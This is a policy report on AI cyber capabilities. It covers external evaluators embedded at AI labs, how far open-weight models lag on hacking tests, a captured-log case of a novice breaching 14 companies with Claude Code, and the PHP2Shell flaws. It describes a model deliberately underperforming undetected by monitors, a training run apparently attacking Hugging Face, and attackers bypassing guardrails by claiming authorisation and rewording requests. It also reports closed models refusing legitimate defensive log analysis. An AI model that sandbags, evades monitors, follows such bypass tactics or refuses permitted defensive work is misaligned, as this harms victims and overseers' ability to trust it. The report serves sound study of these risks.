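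Gyges also objects to personal ties. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR's disclosure lets readers take these ties into account but does not remove them, and sharing a workplace could create more.

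Apollo has worked with OpenAI on scheming research and offers its own monitoring tool, Watcher. This experience makes it well qualified to judge OpenAI's monitoring, but Apollo will also be assessing a company it has collaborated with, partly on a problem its own product addresses.

Rules can reduce some of these conflicts. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially, and OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Some senior US bank examiners are barred for a year after leaving the job from working for a bank they supervised. A similar rule would stop AI evaluators from using an assessment to seek a job with the company they are assessing.

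A narrow scope could mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Transluce has not agreed to examine OpenAI's sandboxes, so it could truthfully report that the company's alignment tests are good even if the sandboxes leak. Apollo's answer is what it calls "meta-transparency," under which OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce described its own conditions before starting. METR reports whether a company has used its right to redact and whether the missing material matters. Such disclosures prevent a company from presenting a partial check as a complete one, provided that people read them.

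### Whether the evaluators can understand what they see

A fully independent evaluator with full access might still miss the important evidence because there is too much to read. The investigators of the July attack had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Reading the message board alone would take one person more than 3,300 hours at ten seconds an entry. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would read about 4 per cent of it.

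The investigators therefore left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. Wijk and colleagues described their methods, warned which results might be imprecise and checked some findings on small samples. This approach works well enough for finding a broad pattern across hundreds of transcripts, but is less suited to finding a single hidden act of sabotage, which the AI model doing the reading might overlook. A future evaluator would also need to be sure that this model did not share the faults of the models under investigation.

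Few people can do this work. METR now has six staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and it reviews risk reports and tests models before release. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators will have to take people off other work, though they think demand will eventually attract more people. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would let a second team check the first team's results, but outsiders cannot check most of METR's evidence from Anthropic this way.

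The models may also become harder to judge. According to figures cited by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling the reasoning it does write. When researchers instruct it to, it can deliberately do badly on a test without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. This doesn't show that Astra would do so without being told to, but it makes a poor score on a dangerous skill weaker evidence that a model lacks that skill.

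Embedded evaluators can partly avoid this problem by studying what models do in ordinary work, which models are less likely to treat as a test. This is one aim of Apollo's pilot, which will also investigate whether training rewards subversion and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. But a model's written reasoning is useful evidence only if training has not taught the model to make it look acceptable. Anthropic has disclosed that, because of a technical error, the content of a model's private notes affected its rewards in 8 per cent of training episodes. An outside evaluator could find such a mistake only with access to the training records.

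### What happens after a serious finding

An embedded evaluator who finds something dangerous can tell the company's staff and management and later publish a report, subject to redactions and perhaps a delay. If the company does nothing, the evaluator can say so publicly or leave. The evaluator cannot stop a training run, and the company has no general legal duty to follow the evaluator's advice.

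Charnock and colleagues propose making a named senior employee responsible for the response and sending unresolved concerns to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's committee twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance, according to testimony by Zico Kolter cited by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's corporate structure. The campaign found this encouraging but wanted to know when and why it had happened. It also saw the events around the Hugging Face attack as a warning sign that OpenAI's non-profit parent may not be supervising the company independently enough.

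Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should eventually be able to take the most serious unresolved cases to a government body. That would help only if officials acted on them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open findings from Federal Reserve supervisors. Those supervisors had legal powers that AI evaluators lack, but they had been slow to use them.

Outside evaluators at OpenAI would have had little time to act, because the run that attacked Hugging Face started 11 days after the June alert. A quarterly report would probably have come too late. An embedded evaluator who saw the alert and disagreed with the decision to continue could have gone straight to the safety committee, but only OpenAI could have called off the run.

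## How well older and open-weight models can hack

Embedded evaluators can watch what happens inside an AI company, but most criminals work outside it, with models that are already on sale or free to download. How much damage these criminals can do depends partly on how far their models trail the newest ones. For open-weight models, researchers measure this lag as the number of months by which the best ones trail the best closed models on a given kind of task.

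### The July 2026 measurement

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026, it published its first analysis of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on two kinds of test.

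Narrow tasks test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, figuring out how software works without its source code, or attacking a website. AISI used 70 of them so that it could compare the results with those of older models. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight usually require an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

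The other kind of test, called a cyber range, is a simulated network in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before stalling. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hackers even when new.

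AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It has more confidence in its results on narrow tasks, because it has many of those and only a few ranges. The range results also don't show whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers,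 so real costs may differ.

That month, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, also rated the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6 and well below that of the strongest closed models (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

### Measurements since July

Three stronger open-weight models followed within five months. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it together. On "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven.

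Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came next. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was holding back the model's weights for two weeks because of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Irregular, the testing firm involved in the summer's incidents, then tested it on 13 multistage attacks based on real cases. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that no publicly tested model of any kind had completed any of these scenarios at the end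 of 2025.

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the lag had "broadly held" while the skill available to anyone had risen. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. On one of them, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That difference is too small to show which model is better, and neither completed the hardest range. The US government had made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 for a time in June, and by November anyone could download a model that did about as well on these tests.

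Moonshot says it tried to prevent this by reducing the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) before publishing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Either the reduction was modest, or a model can get through these networks without writing difficult exploits.

Other groups have measured the lag differently. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines several hacking tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses this index to place GLM-5.3. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag in general ability by finding when a public closed model first matched each open-weight model's score.

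| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
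| AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |

The figures for the lag in hacking ability all fall between four and seven months, even though the groups used different tests. The lag in general ability is shorter, so using it for hacking would understate the lag. The general lag also grows between open-weight releases. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because no better open-weight model had appeared.

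### The gap to unreleased models

These comparisons leave out companies' private models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with those models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best existing models than any figure in the table shows.

This distance may be growing. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in the autumn, and when a company holds back a finished model, comparing its public models with open-weight ones understates its lead. Progress at the frontier has also been unusually fast. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's general index, with a score higher than expected from the earlier trend.

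Open-weight developers may also find it harder to catch up with models they cannot use. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the output of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If some developers keep up by training on other models' output, they cannot do so with a model that is only used inside the company that built it. All of this evidence is indirect, and someone would have to test internal and open-weight models side by side to settle the matter.

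### From test scores to real attacks

A model can score well on a test because it has seen the answer. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reported that memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the researchers examined. Closed models also rely on memory. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which was level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, was significantly weaker on a private programming test whose tasks had not leaked into training data. If open-weight models depend more on memory than closed ones do, their lag on unfamiliar systems is longer than the lag measured in tests.

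The ranges in AISI's July study were also easier to attack than a well-defended company. They had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and their designers had built an attack route into every network. Irregular thinks the strongest closed models are still clearly better at long operations because they recover from setbacks and work more reliably. An attacker who has to stay hidden for weeks needs both qualities.

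Other features of the tests make open-weight models look further behind than they are in practice. AISI made little effort to draw out their best performance. Testers also usually turn off some of the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary criminals cannot do, so the fairest comparison for misuse would be between a downloaded model and a closed one with its filters running. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a test on flaws that were not public, so models could not have memorized them. The open-weight GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on that test, whereas its successor, GLM-5.2, only matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks.

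Low prices also help attackers, who can afford to try repeatedly. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, ten independent attempts would give it a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>), close to the best closed model's success rate on a single attempt. On a real network each failure might alert the defenders, so repetition works better against many weak targets than against one strong one.

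Most tests also measure a model working alone, but criminals can help it. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts at finding and exploiting flaws but did not complete any multistage attack unaided. A person who can suggest what to try next may supply much of what the model lacks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that evaluating a model without its tools and surrounding software understates the risk.

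However, running these models costs money, even though downloading them is free. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, and CAISI ran even the smaller GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with specialised chips. A criminal can rent such servers, but the provider might notice what they are doing.

### One attacker, 14 companies

The best-documented recent case involves a hacker without much skill using AI models that were not at the frontier. In June 2026 a friend of the security researchers at OALABS discovered that someone had broken into their server and was using it to attack other companies. Before cleaning the machine, the friend copied the intruder's working folder, which contained records of more than 1,000 sessions with AI agents. OALABS analysed these records.

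OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for most of the attacks and made limited use of OpenAI's Codex. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) identifies the underlying models as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Both were about six months old when OALABS published its findings.

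The attacker breached at least 14 companies. He often gave only vague instructions, and Claude worked out the technical details and did most of the work. He edited his CV on the hacked server, which revealed his full name and where he lived. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reported that he easily got past most of the agents' guardrails. OALABS found no evidence that he made any money.

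The safeguards hardly slowed him down. Across all the sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He told the agents that the companies had authorised the work, and when a model flagged a request, he reworded it less aggressively, which Uren says worked every time. Security professionals make almost identical requests when a client pays them to test its defences, so a model cannot distinguish them from attackers by the request alone.

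This is strong evidence that older models can make an unskilled person dangerous, but it is only one case. Researchers tend to find the records of careless attackers, and the number of breaches is a poor measure of how well the 14 companies had protected themselves.

Experiments suggest the same. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* compares two sets of results on hacking puzzles. Novices, and even some people with security training, found the harder puzzles very difficult when they had eight hours and a leading chatbot from August 2025. People without security expertise can now solve all the puzzles in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. This is a large drop in the skill required, although puzzles are designed to have solutions and real systems may have no exploitable flaws.

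### Confirmed attacks and predicted ones

AI companies have reported other cases. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That autumn it described an espionage campaign that Booz Allen called the first large one "conducted almost entirely by AI". Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. Google published its report on stolen credentials in 2026.

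Booz Allen adds that suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. It does not name the model, so we can't tell whether the campaign is evidence of what open-weight models can do or what closed ones can.

Neither the OALABS records nor Anthropic's two cases show a criminal using a downloaded model. Claims about such attacks are mostly predictions. Uren thinks the OALABS attacker could easily do the same today with Qwen 3.6, a model that people can run on their own computers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects private agents to help criminals with many parts of their business at once, from breaking into a network to spreading through it. AISI's results make these predictions plausible but don't confirm them. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on the simulated network and did better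 on narrow tasks.

The shortage of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic can find criminals in its records because every request to Claude passes through its systems, but when someone runs a downloaded model privately, no developer has records to search. The victim usually can't tell what software was behind the break-in, as Hugging Face found in July. To confirm another case, researchers would need another lucky find like the OALABS folder.

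### Control over closed and downloaded models

An old closed model remains under its developer's control for as long as the developer offers it. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company can fix such a weakness for every user at once, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out.

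The OALABS case shows the limits of that control. Anthropic and OpenAI could have stopped the attacker, but their safeguards flagged only ten problems in more than 1,000 sessions. The companies can still review their records, close accounts and learn from the failure.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses these options. Users can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, sometimes with abliteration, a method that alters the model's parameters. The developer can still monitor customers who use the model through its own service, but a criminal can run a copy elsewhere.

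Attackers may not need to alter a model to misuse it. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an exploit. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this finding, but Irregular's tests support it, since GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro also refused nothing in AISI's December tests.

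Honest users like downloaded models because they can keep their data private and no company can change or retire the model. An attacker who downloads a model today can also still use it in five years, with the same abilities and probably better tools.

### Whether hackers still need a frontier model

Uren concludes that "straightforward, workaday hacking" no longer requires a frontier model. Research by the security firm XBOW supports him. According to CyberScoop, XBOW found that cheaper models performed strongly on many hacking tasks, including open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and closed models such as Opus 4.7. Many break-ins, including those during Anthropic's tests, also need little sophistication. An attacker who can choose among thousands of targets needs only a few that are badly protected.

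On difficult attacks, however, older and open-weight models do much worse than the best closed models. On ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running in July, models have to turn 898 real flaws into working attacks. Willison quotes results in which Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, GPT-5.5 120 times and GPT-5.4 54 times, while every other combination of model and agent software succeeded fewer than 15 times. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 found a similar gap, using 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious result was making the target run any code the attacker wanted, which the best closed models achieved for 20 flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none.

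These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of attack. A small business with an unpatched server has to worry about models that criminals already have, while a browser maker or a well-defended bank has more to fear from the newest models.

But the range of attacks that are difficult for these models keeps shrinking. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security fixes and asked it to work backwards to the flaws they repaired. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that it built working exploits for eight of them, and that the company's public models built fewer, even without their safeguards. By November, Lee (2026) had used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into working exploits for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). The two tests are not directly comparable, but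 by autumn an open-weight model could carry out a kind of attack that had seemed to require the best closed model in spring.

### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that this mattered less than people feared. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, some commentators predicted disaster if such a model fell into criminal hands. Lambert considered GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach that level, and more than a month after anyone could download it, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April, though attacks, which were already increasing, would have increased faster.

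A wave of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view, "but I'm nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for a costly and turbulent change in how the industry maintains its software, and that he should have given more credit to safety researchers who had discussed this reasonably. He stressed that he is not a security expert.

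He still thinks an exploit is only one part of an attack. The exploits in Epoch's Firefox test worked only when someone visited a website the attacker had prepared, so a criminal would also have to set up the site and get people to visit it. This is a good reason not to count each exploit as a future disaster. But in the OALABS case, an agent did much of the rest of the attack, including finding targets and collecting the data, for someone who apparently could not have done it himself.

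To its credit, Lambert's original argument made a testable prediction, but a month or two is a short test. Criminals need time to adopt a new tool, and victims may not discover a break-in for months and may never learn which model the attacker used.

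## Whether restricting powerful models helps defenders or attackers

An AI model that can find flaws in a program can help criminals break in and help the program's maker repair it. Withholding the model keeps it from both. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on who would have used the model first and how quickly people fix the flaws it finds.

### Saxe's case for wide release

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks that restrictions make everyone less safe. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, set out his argument on 1 July, three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face:

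1. Attackers and defenders can use the same abilities, so what matters is who adopts them, and how fast.
2. Defenders have some advantages. They outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software with AI before they release it.
3. Defenders may also have more to gain. A skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it likes, as companies learn when they pay someone to test their defences.
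4. Attackers already have powerful AI. Open-weight models are only months behind, and attackers can remove their safety training and retrain them for hacking. They are unlikely to rely on closed models, whose developers monitor them.
5. AI companies should therefore offer their best hacking abilities widely, watch for abuse and respond to it quickly.

Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, although he accepts that attackers would benefit. He worries more about Chinese models running commands on servers in democratic countries. He doesn't think the United States and China could cooperate well enough to stop these abilities from spreading.

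A skilled team may gain little from AI, but an unskilled attacker can gain a lot, as the OALABS case showed. The hacker in that case also used closed models, which Saxe expects attackers to avoid, and their safeguards rarely hindered him. Wide release with monitoring would need much better monitoring than he faced.

Saxe is more convincing about what needs fixing. He blames most break-ins on neglected basics, such as exposed administrator pages, outdated software and accounts that need only a password. AI agents could help clear this backlog. But closing an exposed administrator page doesn't require a frontier model, so this is a better argument for spending more on defence than for releasing the strongest models.

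### Early access through Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. In the announcement, which Lambert quotes, the company warned that abilities like the model's would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. If defenders search for flaws first, they can repair them before attackers have a model good enough to find them.

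About 150 organisations have invitation-only access to models including Mythos 5, according to Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East. Yadav describes Mythos 5 as the publicly available Fable 5 without its safety filters. Anthropic approves the organisations in consultation with the US government, and they must be cyber defenders or operators of critical infrastructure.

Members' head start lasts only until attackers have a comparable model. Lambert estimates that open-weight models took about five months to catch up with Mythos Preview and about as long with Mythos 5. Members can move on to newer models, but outsiders may get models that match those about as quickly.

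Yadav objects that no one compiling a list can anticipate who will be attacked next. Hugging Face was not in the programme in July. He adds that Anthropic doesn't publish the list and that most of the developing world has no way to join, so a hospital in Jakarta would have to defend itself with publicly available tools.

A company can widen access without selling an unrestricted model to everyone. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) describes OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which gives open-source projects access to hacking models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders who are short of money. These schemes reach smaller organisations than Glasswing's categories suggest, but OpenAI still decides who gets access.

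### More flaws found than fixed

Glasswing has found many more flaws than software makers have fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) covers a review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, or about 4 per cent of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

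The figure may undercount fixes. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may repair a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. A member that finds and fixes a flaw in its own private software may never list it. But even if the true number of fixes were five times as high, most of the flaws would still be unfixed, and an attacker with a similar model might find them too.

Flaws are also accumulating outside Glasswing. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that by mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers have exploited about 1.4 per cent of the 2026 vulnerabilities, much the same share as before.

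A steady share of a much larger total still leaves defenders facing roughly 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. Attackers will also exploit some of the 2026 flaws for the first time in 2027. But defenders can ignore most of the 100,000 flaws for now if they can identify the few that attackers will use.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026). This shows how much a rich company can do with code it controls, but most of the world's software doesn't have Microsoft's engineers to fix it.

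### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70 per cent of websites use PHP, a free programming language. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. In one of them, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave half-finished data in memory, which PHP could later treat as valid. On a common type of server, this could happen before any of the website's own code ran.

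The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer noticed the memory problem in 2024 while fixing a different issue from an outside audit. Nobody then knew how to attack it. The work repeatedly stalled because every proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing software, and the security team decided by consensus. The foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

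The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July through Patch the Planet, and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and Google's security company Wiz did so on 24 August. Since three teams reported it within two weeks of each other, criminals with similar AI models could probably have found it too.

Calif found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its audit was part of a programme that offers restricted models, but the firm said it had used only generally available ones and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. The foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but says it learned from the August reports how serious the problem was. This supports Saxe, since a skilled outside firm did the crucial work with a model available to the public. It also means that keeping only the most powerful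 models from attackers would not have stopped them from finding this flaw.

The repair took 71 days from Calif's report. The developers secretly shared it with large web hosts and software distributors, planning to publish it on 22 October. Two days before that, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack, which people copied before the firm deleted it. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the developers brought the release forward by a day.

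Early on 21 October, the security firm Chainguard gave the fix to its customers before it was generally available. This also gave attackers a chance to study the fix and work out what flaw it repaired. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing and thought the decision was wrong.

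British and EU cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and companies and governments shut down hundreds of websites. Many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether they had installed it, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). This delay could help attackers even if no AI model was involved.

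Someone had already tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes were released. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, thinks highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that widespread attempts began soon after the release.

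Few of those attempts seem to have succeeded at first. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October the confirmed break-ins were on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and that targets were in four countries. OffSeq, a site that tracks security threats, also lists real attacks on devices made by Palo Alto Networks.

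In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The mass attack that many people feared did not come, but that is weak evidence that the precautions were unnecessary, because large hosts had received the fix in advance and many operators took their sites down. Whittaker also thinks the world was lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Nobody can tell from one episode how much each factor mattered.

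OpenAI treated the discovery as proof that AI can give defenders time to act before criminals do. Defenders did get ten weeks, but the attempt of 17 October shows that at least one attacker caught up before that time was up. On 19 November the developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which was left by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

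An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions its developers no longer support. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a fix. OffSeq lists fixes for some of the older versions too, but owners who have ignored years of updates may not install them.

More powerful models could make the maintainers' job harder before they make it easier. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the small group of volunteers and paid contractors who handle security for PHP's core. Between July and October, they published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps them sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every repair. Wide release would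 bring them more reports, both usable and unusable, and Saxe's plan does not specify who would pay for the extra work.

### Hugging Face and the closed models

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July, closed models refused to analyse the logs of an attack on Hugging Face, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. The logs had more than 17,000 entries, too many for its staff to read quickly without AI.

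Accounts differ on which company's safeguards kept Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, from using tools it was paying for. Yadav names those of Anthropic's Fable 5, while Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* names OpenAI's. Both may be right, since Hugging Face reported trying more than one model.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and longtime advocate of open models, took the episode as clear evidence that open-weight models make defence easier. He also pointed out that none of the sensitive logs or stolen credentials had to leave Hugging Face. That advantage would have remained even if a closed model had complied.

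The case shows that a filter that checks only the request can block a defender. Similar filters had let the OALABS attacker through. A developer that knew who its customers were, and could quickly confirm that one was under attack, would have a better chance of telling defenders from attackers. OpenAI has since invited Hugging Face into its restricted-access programme, but Yadav notes that this will not help the next victim.

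The case does not show that safeguards do more harm than good. Nobody knows how many criminals the same filters stopped that month, and successful refusals rarely make the news. Hugging Face also shut the intruder out and finished its analysis, so the refusals probably delayed it but did little other harm. A smaller company without the staff or hardware to run GLM-5.2 might have been stuck.

Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, conceded in August that it is harder to impose protections in advance on everyone who uses an open model.

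### What a delay is worth

The value of a head start depends on repairs. Suppose the makers of a popular program get a new AI model and find a serious flaw on the first day. They need 70 days to release a fix, about as long as PHP's developers took. Attackers will not have a comparable model for 150 days, but once the fix is public they can study it and build an attack in five days. From then on, they have a 2 per cent chance each day of breaking into any site that has not installed the fix.

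If defenders get no head start, both sides get the model on the same day, and in the worst case attackers find the flaw immediately. The table compares the chance of a break-in at three sites.

| Site | No head start | Head start of 150 days |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the fix after 2 days | 77% | 0% |
| Installs the fix after 60 days | 93% | 67% |
| Never installs it | Close to 100% eventually | Close to 100% eventually |

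The head start protects the fast site completely, but the slow site is still more likely than not to be broken into. Doubling the head start to 300 days would not change any of these numbers, because attackers learn about the flaw from the fix on day 70 either way. Extra time helps only while the makers are still working on the repair. A longer head start could therefore matter a great deal for the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's ledger not marked as fixed, if someone is working on them.

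Restricting closed models might also help defenders by making it harder to turn a published fix into an attack. But Lee's work on Firefox showed that an open-weight model can already do this in some cases.

An AI company that delays a model to protect the public could do more good by using those months to pay software maintainers to write and test fixes. Website owners who rarely update their software would benefit more from a web host that installs the fixes for them than from another delay.

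## Whether slowing or testing new models would reduce hacking with available ones

Slowing the development of closed models, or testing them before release, would do almost nothing to reduce hacking with models that people can already use. A criminal who has downloaded GLM-5.3, for example, can keep using it whatever Anthropic or OpenAI decides about its next model. These measures could reduce hacking with future open-weight models, but how much depends on whether the developers of those models need American models to make progress.

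### Models already in use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in every hacking case used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations.

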